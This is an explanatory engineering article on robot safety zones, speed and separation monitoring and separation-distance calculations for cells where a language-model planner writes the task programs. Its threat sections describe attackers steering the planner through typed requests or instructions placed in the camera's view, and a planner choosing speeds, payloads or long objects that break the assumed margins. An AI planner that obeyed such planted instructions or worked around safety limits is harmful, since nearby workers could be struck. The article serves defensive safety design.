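# Speed and separation monitoring and safety-rated workspace zones for robots, and how well they confine a robot directed by an untrusted language model

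## What the zones are, and where a language-model planner sits above them

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves tools or workpieces. It can injure people nearby by striking, crushing or trapping them, so factories have traditionally fenced it off. Two electronic methods can replace the fence. In speed and separation monitoring (SSM), sensors detect people, and the robot slows or stops so that it never reaches them while moving. In a safety-rated workspace zone, a separate controller tracks the robot's own position instead of detecting people, and stops the arm if it leaves a set space or exceeds a set speed. "Safety-rated" means that engineers have designed and assessed the function to keep dangerous faults below a stated rate.

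Engineers developed both methods for robots that repeat a program written by a person. Some robots now take their tasks from a large language model, which may make mistakes and may be manipulated by other people. How much protection the zones still give depends first on where the model sits relative to the safety equipment.

### One cell and its two paths

In an invented example cell, a robot arm on a steel table packs metal housings into trays. There is no fence. A laser scanner near the floor sweeps a beam across the workshop and measures the distance to whatever the beam meets. The integrator, the company that assembled the cell, has drawn two areas on the scanner's map. A person who enters the outer one, the warning field, slows the robot, and a person who enters the inner one, the protective field, stops it. The integrator has also set a software limit, an invisible box around the table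 that the arm must not leave. This still counts as a "robot cell" under the current standard. According to *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can replace a fence.

A language model chooses the tasks. It receives typed requests from the staff and pictures from a camera above the table. The planner is the model and any software that turns it into an agent.

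Suppose a worker types a request to pack the blue housings first. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, divides what happens next into planning, translation, execution and feedback. The planner breaks the request into steps: find a blue housing, grasp it, put it in the tray. Translation software turns each step into code, such as a function call or a short script. The result passes through robot middleware, often ROS (the Robot Operating System), a set of open-source libraries and tools that separate programs use to exchange messages. One of those programs computes a path for the arm. The motion controller in the robot's cabinet converts the path into a stream of joint positions, and the drives feed each motor the current it needs to follow them. The camera records what happened, and the planner chooses the next step.

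The draft vocabulary in the International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics* (2025) separates the control program, which only the manufacturer may modify after installation, from the task program, the instructions for one specific job. A designated person, the task programmer, normally prepares the task program. In the example cell, the language-model planner does this instead, preparing a new task program for every request. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, calls a robot's movements predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant. With the planner, the program also varies, so the people beside the arm are less able to predict its movements.

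The safety path starts at the scanner and bypasses all of this. When a leg enters the protective field, the scanner switches off its output signals to the safety controller, the separate, safety-rated part of the control system. The safety controller also reads the joint positions and compares them with the limits the integrator stored. If someone is in the protective field, or the arm has crossed a limit, the safety controller stops the robot regardless of what the motion program commands. Once the motors lose power, spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints.

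The planner chooses the robot's motions but cannot keep the power on, and the safety controller can only stop those motions. The safety controller receives positions, speeds and presence signals, not the worker's typed request, so no wording can change its inputs. The drawback is that it has no information about the purpose of a movement.

This is a good trade for one class of danger. Huang and colleagues observe that a command to move forward may be safe in open space and catastrophic beside a person, which makes robot commands hard to screen by their text. The scanner measures the distance to the person, which the text leaves out.

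All of this assumes that the two paths are separate. If a developer writes the slow-down as a ROS program that uses the planner's camera, the robot may behave the same way in a demonstration, but the cell has no safety-rated separation monitoring.

### What each safety function does

In the simplest form of SSM, as OSHA describes it, the robot stops when a worker enters the monitored area and can resume after everyone has left. In many cells, the robot instead slows at the first detection and stops if the person comes closer. SSM maintains the protective separation distance, which is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part at a given moment. This distance grows with the speed of both and with the time the robot needs to react and brake. SSM does not rule out contact, since a person may still walk up to an arm that has already stopped and touch it.

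A software limit bounds the joint angles or the position of the arm in space. It applies whether or not people are in the room, and needs no sensor to detect them. A steel end stop on a joint does a similar job mechanically, but nobody can change it through software, which protects it from tampering by that route but also makes legitimate changes harder.

Monitored speed compares the robot's actual speed with a limit and triggers a stop if the robot exceeds it. The motion controller does the slowing. In the example cell, it reduces the speed when someone enters the warning field, and the safety controller checks that it has done so. OSHA says a safety function should monitor speed wherever safety depends on it. In manual mode, when a programmer may be standing within reach of the robot, the limit is 250 millimetres per second.

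In a monitored standstill, the arm stays still with its motors powered, and the safety controller cuts the power if the arm moves. The older US standard called this a safety-rated monitored stop. According to OSHA, it lets the robot resume sooner and causes less wear, and the robot may restart automatically if the system has confirmed that nobody is left in the space. With a planner in charge, the first movement after a restart may differ from the one the person interrupted.

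One of OSHA's accident examples involves such a restart, with no language model in the system. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The stop had worked, but the restart condition was wrong, so the clean sensor signalled the robot to resume its program and the arm struck the worker.

Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact between the robot and a person, provided that force and pressure stay below injury limits. A manufacturer can meet these limits by making the robot light and weak, or by fitting sensors, such as torque sensors in every joint, that trigger the safety controller to slow or stop the arm. The limits depend on which part of the body the robot touches and whether the person can recoil or is trapped against something. Even under PFL, the robot should not touch the face, temples or throat.

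PFL is also the function most sensitive to the planner's choices. Its limits apply to the workpiece as well as the arm, and OSHA tells integrators to measure the pressure of each expected contact before the factory acceptance test. If the planner has the arm pick up a screwdriver instead of a rounded housing, the contact is no longer the one the integrator measured, even if the arm moves at the same speed in the same place. Many cells combine PFL with SSM, so the arm runs fast when nobody is near and slows to a speed at which contact is tolerable when someone approaches.

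### Spaces and stops

Safety engineers describe a cell as a set of spaces, most of which nest inside one another. ISO's draft vocabulary defines the maximum space as everything that the moving parts of the robot, its tool and the workpiece can sweep. Limiting devices confine the robot to a portion of it called the restricted space, which in the example cell is the box around the table. The operating space is the part of the restricted space that the robot uses while it runs its task program. The safeguarded space is where safeguards are active, and it may change while the robot runs.

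Sources differ on the name of the last zone. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, a comparison of the old and new standards, that the 2025 edition renamed it "protected space". ISO's English text still uses "safeguarded space". The French text uses *espace protégé*, which may be the source of "protected space".

Of the zones, the operating space is the one that a language model makes unpredictable. With a fixed program, an engineer can run the cycle, watch where the arm goes and arrange the workplace around it. A planner has no fixed cycle, so it is safer to assume that the arm may go anywhere in the restricted space, at any speed the monitoring allows. A software limit that was set wide because the fixed program never goes near it gives much less protection once the program is open-ended.

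Stops come in three categories, which IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines by what happens to the power:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the motors at once and leaves the brakes to halt the arm.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to slow the arm under control and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** also slows the arm under control but leaves the power on, which is why it needs a monitored standstill afterwards.

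A category 0 stop relies on the fewest working components. A category 1 stop is gentler on the machine and can keep the arm on its path while it slows, but it depends on the drives working until the arm stops.

A person triggers an emergency stop, whereas a safety function triggers a protective stop. In ISO's draft definition, a protective stop keeps the program logic intact so that the robot can restart easily. In the example cell, a protective stop therefore interrupts the planner's plan without cancelling it, and a bad plan is still there when the field clears.

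### The standards behind the functions

The central standard is ISO 10218, which has two parts. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and covers the robot alone. ISO's *Robotics* treats the robot as an incomplete machine because it does nothing useful until someone installs it with a tool and a task. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025) on applications and cells, is for the integrators who install it. ISO published revisions of the 2011 editions of both parts in February 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports that the revision took nearly eight years.

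ISO published a technical specification on human-robot collaboration, ISO/TS 15066 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2016), between the two editions. It added detail on SSM and PFL, which the 2011 standard had covered only briefly. The new Part 2 includes most of its requirements, and a binding annex now covers the separation distance for SSM. ISO still lists the specification as published, and has listed it as due for revision since June 2025.

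ISO 13855 covers how far a safeguard must be from a hazard, given how fast parts of the human body approach. The new Part 2 cites the 2010 edition by date, so that edition applies even if a newer one exists.

The vocabulary changed in 2025, which matters when reading older literature. The 2011 edition used the phrase "safety-rated soft axis and space limiting". Hartmann and colleagues explain that "software limiting" and "dynamic limiting" have replaced it. Dynamic limiting covers limits that change with the operating conditions, such as a box that shrinks while a worker loads parts at one end of the table.

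ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot" and now uses only "collaborative application". The reasoning is that nobody can validate an arm as safe to work beside without knowing its tool, workpiece and job. The usual example is a light arm that becomes dangerous when it holds a blade.

That second change matters for language models because ISO's definition of a robot application includes the task program, along with the robot system, the workpieces and the supporting equipment. A planner that writes a new task program for each request keeps changing part of what the integrator validated. The integrator could instead validate the envelope, by showing that any motion within the restricted space and below the speed limit is acceptable with the objects in reach. That is a much stronger claim than that one program is safe, and it fails as soon as an unassessed object comes within the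 gripper's reach.

The revision is taking effect gradually. Part 1 became a European standard in March 2025, and according to ISO's European edition, national bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards. OSHA's guide is still based on the 2012 US standard. Part 1 does not apply to robots built before its publication, so cells designed to the older rules will remain in use for years.

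Both parts of ISO 10218 cover only workplaces with trained or at least employed adults. They exclude consumer products and service robots used among the public, so a certificate under the standard gives no assurance about a language-model robot in a kitchen or a shop. They also exclude the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, and the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal.

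### Three grades of threat

In the mildest case, the planner makes mistakes without anyone attacking it. It misreads a request, mistakes one object for another or proposes a movement that makes no physical sense. Small differences in phrasing can cause such errors. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that a robot may behave differently when asked to "grab" a ball off a table than when asked to "pick up" the ball from the table.

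The next grade is a planner that an attacker steers through its inputs. The attacker might type a request that gets round the model's training, or leave written instructions where the camera will pick them up. For safety purposes, it is simplest to assume the attacker can make the planner issue any command available to it. In this grade, the attacker cannot tamper with anything below the planner. Huang and colleagues describe a similar "gray-box" attacker, who knows which model runs the robot and how software calls it but has no access to the motor controllers or the hardware safety filters. They assume this lack of access, and whether it holds in a particular cell depends on the cell's wiring and network.

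The most serious grade of attacker can also reach the robot's network. This attacker can send motion commands without going through the planner, and may be able to change the stored safety settings, enlarging the box around the table or raising the speed limit. The safety controller would then enforce the wrong limits even if it worked perfectly. The 2025 edition addresses this danger, which the 2011 edition left out. Manufacturers must now assess cyber threats and, according to Hartmann and colleagues' summary of the clause, add protections such as user authentication and encrypted protocols where a threat could become a safety risk.

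In the first two grades the planner is untrusted, so safety must not depend on its output, which may be wrong or chosen by an attacker. These grades can overlap with the network attacker, because many planners run as agents that can execute code and open network connections. If such an agent shares a network with the software that configures the safety controller, an attacker who steers the agent may already have access to that network. The cell designer has to block this route deliberately, because the definitions of SSM and software limits don't cover it.

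The standards do not settle how much of this an integrator must plan for. Part 2 covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which surely includes a planner that misunderstands a request. It is debatable whether that also includes a planner acting on a stranger's hidden instructions, though this becomes harder to call unforeseeable as more attacks are published.

### Three questions about the same cell

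Calling the example cell "safe" can mean different things, so a question about its safety may get an answer to a different question from the one intended. Whether the robot stays in its space is a geometric question. The software limit addresses it directly, and the planner's intentions don't affect the answer as long as the safety settings are intact.

Confining the arm is not enough to keep people unharmed. An arm that never leaves its box can still crush a hand inside it, so the cell also needs SSM or PFL. The arm can also injure someone outside the box without leaving it. OSHA lists flying objects among the hazards of robot work, including workpieces that a gripper lets go, and a planner could command a release during a fast swing. The scanner would detect nothing wrong, because no person would have come too close.

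None of these functions measures whether the robot is doing the authorised task. An attacker might have the planner pack cracked housings with the sound ones, or leave out a part that the customer's safety depends on. The arm would stay inside its permitted zone, keep below its speed limit and stop for anyone who approached, so the safety functions would not prevent the trays from being shipped.

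## Worst-case calculation: how far away the robot must stop

The integrator of the example cell has to decide how far from the robot the edge of the protective field should be. If the field is too small, a person can reach the arm while it is still moving, and if it is too large, anyone who walks past stops production. The usual method is to add up the distances that the person and the robot could cover between detection and standstill in the worst case, plus margins for error. This requires only speeds, times and error margins, so the integrator can do it before the cell is built. Some of these numbers depend on the person and the sensor, but others depend on what the robot is doing at the time, which the planner decides in this cell.

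### The distance, term by term

Suppose a person crosses the edge of the field at time t₀. For a short reaction time T_r, the robot keeps moving as before while the scanner confirms the detection, the safety controller processes the signal and the brakes engage. The robot then brakes for a stopping time T_s. The person, who may not have noticed, keeps walking towards the arm throughout.

Three movements use up the gap. The person covers a distance S_h during the reaction time and the stopping time together. The robot covers S_r during the reaction time, and then its braking distance S_s. In ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification on human-robot collaboration, each is an integral of speed over time:

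S_h = ∫ v_h(t) dt, from t₀ to t₀ + T_r + T_s

S_r = ∫ v_r(t) dt, from t₀ to t₀ + T_r

S_s = ∫ v_s(t) dt, from t₀ + T_r to t₀ + T_r + T_s

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, and v_s is the robot's speed while it brakes.

Three margins come on top. The intrusion distance C is how far a part of the body can get past the edge of the field before the sensor responds. A scanner that reliably detects a leg may miss the hand stretched out in front of it. Z_d covers the error in the measured position of the person, and Z_r the error in the robot's own position. The protective separation distance S_p is the sum of all six:

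S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

ISO's definition allows the distance to be fixed or variable. A fixed distance suits a scanner field of constant size. A variable distance lets the robot work faster when the person is further away, but it requires a sensor that measures the person's position.

Nobody knows in advance how a person's speed will vary from moment to moment, so integrators replace the integrals with constant speeds. Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, a survey of sensors that detect nearby objects without contact, give the linear form:

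S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Unless the system measures the person's speed, v_h is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

The survey does the calculation for the UR10e, an arm made by Universal Robots, using a top speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a braking distance of 50 mm. The result is 0.236 m, before adding C and the uncertainty about the person. This is very short, partly because the reaction time covers only two cycles of the robot's control loop and no sensor delay. The person's travel accounts for 0.166 m, the robot's travel during the reaction time for 0.02 m and the braking distance for 0.05 m, while the uncertainty about the robot's position adds only 0.05 mm. However, an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds would travel 250 mm, not 50 mm. The figures are consistent only if some other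 limit keeps the arm slow enough to stop within 50 mm, in which case it never reaches 5 m/s.

Inputs that describe expected behaviour can also be too mild. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates a distance for a smaller arm, with the person moving at 0.8 m/s and the robot at 0.3 m/s, on the grounds that the workspace is small. Using the standard 1.6 m/s for the person would add 0.18 m. Typical speeds may be good enough for that calculation, which illustrates how to tune a controller, but a protective field also has to work when someone is hurrying.

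Annex L of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 gives the formulas for the separation distance. According to Hartmann and colleagues, they are the same formulas as in the 2016 specification. The integrator must also tell the user the stopping distances and the number of people that the SSM function allows for. Someone who later connects a planner to an existing cell can then at least look up part of what the distance was based on.

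### Fields that stay in one place

The scanner in the example cell does not follow a person around. It only signals that someone is inside a fixed area. ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place safeguards, covers this arrangement with a shorter formula, which Drives and Controls' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025) gives in its 2024 version:

S = K·T + D_DS + Z

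K is the approach speed, and T is the overall response time from detection to standstill. D_DS is the reaching distance, which older texts call the intrusion distance C. Z is the extra distance added for factors specific to the application, such as measurement errors, reflections or brakes that lose torque.

K is 2.0 m/s for a moving hand or arm and 1.6 m/s for a walking person. If a calculation at 2.0 m/s gives more than 500 mm, the integrator may repeat it at 1.6 m/s, but the result must not fall below 500 mm. T can be either the highest of ten measurements or the sum of the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance.

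The robot's speed affects this formula only through the time the robot takes to stop, because S is the distance from the edge of the field to the hazard zone, not to the arm. If the hazard zone contains every place the arm can be, it already includes the arm's travel towards the person.

That zone is hard to draw. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the text of ISO 13855, bases the zone around a moving hazard on the range of the moving parts, which a note equates with the operating space. A planner has no fixed operating space, so the integrator has to measure from the edge of the restricted space instead and add the distance the arm overshoots while stopping at a software limit.

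The 2024 edition also has a formula for moving hazards, which adds a term for the machine's own travel. If the machine brakes steadily and does not accelerate first, that term equals the speed times the reaction time, plus the braking distance. These are S_r and S_s again, so in this case the general standard and the robot standard include the same movements. The general standard also includes the extra distance the machine travels if it speeds up during the response time. A program written by a person seldom speeds the robot up just as somebody walks in, but a planner might.

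*3D detection zone* (2026), from the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), works through the fixed-field formula for a robot. In its example, a sensor above the robot monitors a cylinder around it whose radius is the robot's reach plus S. The walking speed is 1600 mm/s, the response time 0.3 seconds and the position uncertainty 50 mm. The example compares three values of the detection capability, which is the size of the smallest object the sensor detects reliably. This size is one of the terms added to get S, because a body part may have to be that far inside the field before the sensor responds.

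| Detection capability | Walking (K·T) | Reaching distance | Position uncertainty | Object size | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 50 mm | 55 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 50 mm | 70 mm | 1450 mm |
| 200 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 50 mm | 200 mm | 1580 mm |

Improving the sensor's detection capability from 200 mm to 70 mm shortens the required separation distance by only 130 mm, while improving it from 70 mm to 55 mm shortens it by a further 477 mm. Nearly all of the second reduction comes from the reaching distance. A sensor with a capability of 55 mm typically detects an arm once the elbow has entered the field, so only the forearm and hand can be inside unnoticed. A sensor with a capability of 70 mm may miss the arm, so the integrator must assume the whole arm is stretched out towards the robot before the body triggers a stop.

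The reaching distance jumps when the sensor's detection capability, d, passes 55 mm. For fine sensors such as light curtains, the distance is 8(d − 14) mm, with d in millimetres, which gives 208 mm at d = 40. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses this formula. From 40 to 55 mm, DGUV's formula is 12(d − 40) + 208, which rises from 208 mm to 388 mm. Just above 55 mm, the distance becomes 850 mm. Near this threshold, an integrator can therefore reduce the distance by almost half a metre by choosing a sensor with a slightly smaller d.

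The gain also depends on which edition applies. The range from 40 to 55 mm is new, and the 2010 edition treated a 55 mm sensor as too coarse to detect an arm. ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition, so on a strict reading the 850 mm reaching distance would also apply to the first row, and S would be 1435 mm instead of 973 mm. ISO gives the robot standard precedence where it differs from the general one, so an integrator who wants the smaller field should settle this with the assessor first.

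### How the distance grows with speed

To see the effect of the robot's speed, it helps to write the braking distance in terms of speed too. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, do this for cells with a laser scanner near the floor. If the robot brakes at a constant deceleration a, it needs a time v/a to stop from speed v and travels v²/(2a) while doing so. The radius R of the protective field must then be at least

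R = v·T_r + v_h(T_r + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

where C now includes the scanner's measurement tolerance. The table uses a reaction time of 0.1 s, a deceleration of 4 m/s², a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and 0.85 m for C, the length of an outstretched arm.

| | Robot at 0.25 m/s | Robot at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot during the reaction time | 0.03 m | 0.15 m |
| Person until the robot stops | 0.26 m | 0.76 m |
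| Robot while braking | 0.01 m | 0.28 m |
| Intrusion distance C | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Total R | 1.14 m | 2.04 m |

The speed is six times higher in the second column, but the total less than doubles, because about a metre of it does not depend on the robot's speed. That metre is the reaching arm plus the distance the person travels during the reaction time. The part that does depend on speed rises nearly eightfold, from 0.13 m to 1.03 m, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed and a robot that takes longer to stop also gives the person more time to walk. Raising the speed from zero to 1.5 m/s adds about a metre to the total, and raising it from 1.5 to 3 m/s would add another 1.6 m, bringing the total to 3.64 m.

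C may have to be larger for a scanner near the floor, because a person can lean over its horizontal field with an arm outstretched. DGUV puts that reach at up to 1.2 m, which would add 0.35 m to both totals.

Deceleration is the other quantity that matters a good deal, but an integrator can't simply demand more of it. Bajrami and colleagues point out that for robots with large payloads, the drive train and the loads that the fixture and workpiece can bear limit how hard the arm can brake. If the deceleration drops from 4 to 2 m/s², the distance at 1.5 m/s grows from 2.04 to 2.92 m. At 0.25 m/s it grows only from 1.14 to 1.25 m, so an error in the assumed deceleration matters much less for a slow robot.

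In practice the floor space is often settled first and the speed has to fit. Solving the equation for v gives the highest speed for a given distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use it in this form as the baseline for their experiments, with d₀ as the measured distance to the person:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(d₀ − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

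Their parameters are a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a C of 0.25 m. The robot may move at 1.41 m/s when the person is 2 m away and at 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away. Once the person is closer than 0.49 m, the robot has to stand still, because a walking person would cover the distance left after subtracting C during the reaction time alone.

By the same equation, a coarse sensor lowers the robot's allowed speed. In the robot cell from the table, where C is 850 mm, a 1.5 m field allows 0.81 m/s. A finer sensor that reduces C to 388 mm would raise this to 1.41 m/s with the same field.

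### Objections to the terms

The arithmetic in this calculation is undisputed, but Jeremy Marvel and Rick Norcross, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, questioned its inputs in *Implementing speed and separation monitoring in collaborative robot workcells* (2017).

They object that people do not always walk, and that someone may run, or trip and fall towards the robot. ISO 13855 excludes running, jumping and falling from its scope. ISO defends the standard speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", which is a reasonable argument for ordinary working days but a weak one for emergencies. At 1.5 m/s in the table above, the robot takes 0.475 s to stop after the detection. A person running at 3 m/s covers 1.43 m in that time instead of 0.76 m. The 0.85 m allowed for an outstretched arm may cover the difference if the runner's arms happen to be down, but it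 does not help someone who falls with both hands out.

A further objection is that "directed speed", the specification's term for the speeds of person and robot, is ambiguous. Parma and colleagues read it as the component of speed along the line between a point on the robot and a point on the person, so an arm sweeping sideways past someone has a directed speed of zero. For an arm moving at 1.5 m/s, this would remove the robot's own travel from the sum and cut the distance from 2.04 to 1.61 m. The reduction may be justified for a fixed program that always sweeps sideways, but not if the arm can turn towards the person during the reaction time. With a planner in charge, it is more cautious to count the arm's full speed whatever its direction.

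Marvel and Norcross also warn that the system may calculate the distance for a part of the robot that is not the closest to the person. The definition covers any moving hazardous part, but software often follows one point at the tip of the tool. The robot's elbow may be closer to the person than that point, and a workpiece in the gripper may extend well beyond it.

Their last objection concerns C, whose values come from ISO 13855. That standard was written with stationary machines in mind, such as a press behind a light curtain, where a hand passes through a fixed plane towards a fixed danger. A robot moves while the hand is reaching. And if a sensor tracks the hands themselves, adding a full arm's length may count the same distance twice. The 2024 edition addresses part of this with a formula for moving hazards, but the robot standard cites the 2010 edition by date, so the new formula does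 not automatically apply to robot cells.

These objections show that "worst case" means the worst case under a list of assumptions, not that the distances are useless. A planner can break the assumptions about the robot, while the assumptions about people stay the same whoever writes the robot's program.

### What an untrusted planner can change

The integrator has to check whether the worst possible commands from a planner could make any term in the sum larger than the value used for it in the calculation.

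| Term | What the planner can influence | What limits the term |
|---|---|---|
| Person's speed v_h | Nothing directly | An assumption about people |
| Reaction time T_r | Nothing, if the safety path is separate | The sensor, safety controller and brakes |
| Robot's speed v_r | Any speed the motion controller accepts | A monitored speed limit |
| Stopping time T_s and braking distance S_s | Speed, load and pose of the arm | The speed limit, and stopping data for the worst load and pose |
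| Intrusion distance C | Normally nothing | The sensor's resolution and the height of the field |
| Uncertainty about the person Z_d | A little, through the objects it moves near the sensor | Supplements for reflections, and the layout |
| Uncertainty about the robot Z_r | The size of whatever the gripper holds | The largest object within reach |

Let u be everything the planner chooses, and let U be the set of all such choices that the safety-rated limits and the physical layout allow. The field is large enough for any planner if its radius is at least the maximum of S_p(u) over all u in U. A field sized to S_p for the expected program is only guaranteed to be large enough for that one choice of u.

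Suppose the original program never exceeded 0.25 m/s near the open side of the cell, and the integrator sized the field at 1.14 m. The monitored speed limit stayed at 1.5 m/s because the program needed that speed elsewhere. If the planner now moves the arm at 1.5 m/s near the open side, the field there should be 2.04 m. By the assumption behind C, a person's hand may be 0.85 m inside the field before the scanner responds, which leaves 0.29 m between the hand and the arm. They approach each other at 3.1 m/s and meet after about 0.094 s. The reaction time is 0.1 s, so the arm hits the hand at full speed, before braking begins, even though every component has worked as specified.

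The integrator can restore the margin by enlarging the field to 2.04 m, or by setting the monitored limit to 0.25 m/s wherever the field is 1.14 m deep. Either change preserves the margin whatever speed the planner commands, provided the safety controller enforces the limit independently of the motion program.

Acceleration is easier to overlook because the linear formula assumes the robot's speed stays constant during the reaction time. Suppose the arm is moving at 0.25 m/s when the person enters, and the planner's program then accelerates it at 4 m/s². By the time the brakes engage, the arm is moving at 0.65 m/s, and the required distance has grown from 1.14 to 1.37 m. Nothing prevents this acceleration if 0.25 m/s is only the program's usual speed, but if it is a monitored limit, the safety controller reacts as soon as the arm exceeds it, so much less of the increase can develop.

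A robot arm is harder to stop when it carries a heavy object or is fully extended, and the planner decides both what to pick up and how to carry it. Zones and speed limits don't restrict the object's weight. The integrator can instead use stopping data for the heaviest permitted load in the worst pose, which takes up more floor space but means the calculation doesn't depend on the planner's choices. Data from the expected housings on the expected path would still depend on them. Measured stopping times are valid only for the loads, poses and speeds used in the measurement.

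The cap on the load must also be enforced. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on the payload setting, the tool centre point setting and the parameters of the safety functions. For the safety parameters, Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition calls for checksums and protection against unauthorised changes. If the task program can declare the payload, though, an untrusted planner can declare the gripper empty while the gripper is holding a heavy casting. The calculation should not depend on any value that the planner can write.

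A longer workpiece reaches closer to the person and moves faster at its tip. If an arm's gripper moves at 1.5 m/s on a circle one metre in radius, and the planner picks up a rod that extends half a metre further out, the tip of the rod moves at 2.25 m/s. With the same braking time, and assuming the tip moves straight towards the person, the field should begin 2.26 m from the tip. A field based on the bare gripper begins only 1.54 m from the tip. The gripper itself may stay inside its software limit and below its speed limit throughout.

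Unlike speed, the length of a held object usually has no safety-rated monitor, so the limit has to be physical. An integrator can include the longest object within reach in the tool's dimensions and keep longer objects away. This is easy in the example cell as long as the table holds only housings and trays. The limit no longer holds if someone leans a broom against the table, because a planner that acts on camera images may well have the robot move the broom out of the way.

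The planner can affect the remaining terms only indirectly, and more weakly. DGUV lists a supplement for measurement errors when a retroreflector is close to the sensor, and a planner could have the robot put a part with reflective tape there. It could also have the robot hold up a large sheet under an overhead sensor, which could hide a person behind the sheet. DGUV's design handles the sheet by extending the monitored zone upwards in a cone to the sensor, so that any object blocking the view counts as an intrusion and stops the robot. The planner does not control the person's speed, but a person may lunge for something the robot drops.

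Pose affects distance as well as braking, because it determines where the arm is. A field measured from the edge of the restricted space already allows for every pose. If a system measures from the arm's current position, it must calculate the distance from safety-rated joint sensors and the full outline of the arm and tool, not from the position the planner reports.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a robot that lacks most of these caps. It walks, so it can approach the light curtain from the inside, and the closing speed is the sum of its own speed and the person's. Its stopping time depends on its balance software and where it is in its stride, because it might fall over if it simply lost power. The study bounds the closing speed by constraining the robot's waypoints and commanded speed, and reports the result as a worst-case bound rather than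 a certified separation. This approach is fair for a trusted program on a test site. However, a language-model planner would supply those waypoints and speeds itself, so the bound would hold only while the planner kept to the limits, unless a separate safety-rated function enforced them.

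## Design analysis: how software limits and sensors enforce a zone

The calculated distances are valid only if something outside the planner's control enforces the speeds and positions they assume. The software limit does this for the arm, and a sensor that reports to the safety controller does it for people. Both have gaps that the integrator must close through configuration, and most of these gaps matter more when a planner writes the program.

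### Inside a software limit

Every motor in a robot arm already has a position sensor, because the drive needs one to control the motor. A software limit reuses these sensors. FANUC's *Dual Check Safety Function Operator's Manual* (2012) describes how the company's robots do this. Two independent processors in the robot's cabinet read the position and speed of each motor. They calculate where each part of the arm is from the joint angles and the known lengths of the arm's links, compare the result with the stored limits, and cross-check each other's data. If the arm has crossed a limit, the system cuts the motor power through two separate channels. By default, it repeats the check every 8 milliseconds.

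Each joint's angle must lie between a minimum and a maximum. For a flat boundary in space, let n be a unit vector pointing out of the permitted space, and let d be the plane's distance from the robot's base in that direction. A point p on the arm is inside if n·p ≤ d. To account for the gripper's thickness, the integrator can enclose it in a sphere of radius r around p, and the condition becomes n·p + r ≤ d. A box requires six such conditions. FANUC's system also accepts a polygon with up to eight corners and an upper and lower height.

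SafeMove, from the Swiss manufacturer ABB, makes two separate comparisons, according to ABB's *Application manual* (2025). It first compares the motor positions that the main computer commanded with the positions that the sensors measured. A gap larger than the normal lag means that the drive is not following its commands. It then compares the robot's position and speed with the configured limits, using two processors that calculate in parallel. SafeMove also checks each motor's sensor, a resolver, which outputs the sine and cosine of the motor's angle. The squares of these two values must add up to about 1, and a damaged signal will usually change that sum.

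A bad command from the planner passes the first of these comparisons because the drive executes the command correctly, so the measured position matches the ordered one. The command fails only the second comparison, when the arm reaches a limit. Protection against a bad plan therefore depends on the stored limits, since the duplicated channels protect against broken hardware.

The design aims to prevent any single fault from disabling the function, and to keep the robot in a safe state until someone corrects a detected fault. However, it assumes that the position calculation starts from the correct zero for each joint. If someone replaces a motor and sets its zero a few degrees off, both processors calculate the same wrong position, so their results still match. SafeMove checks for this by comparing the joint positions with stored values while the robot is in a known pose. ABB still requires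 the integrator to verify each installed robot, because mechanical deviations could also make the measurement wrong.

ABB's first comparison also depends on the load. SafeMove calculates the lag it accepts from the payload setting, and outside forces on the arm change the real lag. For work such as grinding, where the tool has to press on something, the integrator can relax the check in limited areas. A planner that picks up unexpected objects would probably cause false alarms more often than missed detections, but frequent false alarms give staff a reason to widen the tolerance.

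### What the limit covers

A software limit checks only the shapes that have been modelled. FANUC's system includes a model of the arm, but the integrator must add one for the gripper and anything else attached to the flange, the mounting face at the end of the arm. In one of FANUC's examples, the added model is a sphere with a radius of 280 mm. If the planner has the gripper pick up a rod that sticks out half a metre beyond that sphere, the rod can cross the boundary by half a metre without triggering an alarm.

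FANUC handles held parts by storing two models and switching between them. Its example uses a 450 × 420 × 800 mm box for the empty gripper and a 750 × 600 × 1400 mm box, about four times the volume, for the gripper with a workpiece. Each model has its own safety-rated input to verify that it is the right one. This suits a cell with one kind of workpiece. If a planner may pick up anything within reach, it is safer to use the larger model all the time, although this reduces the usable workspace.

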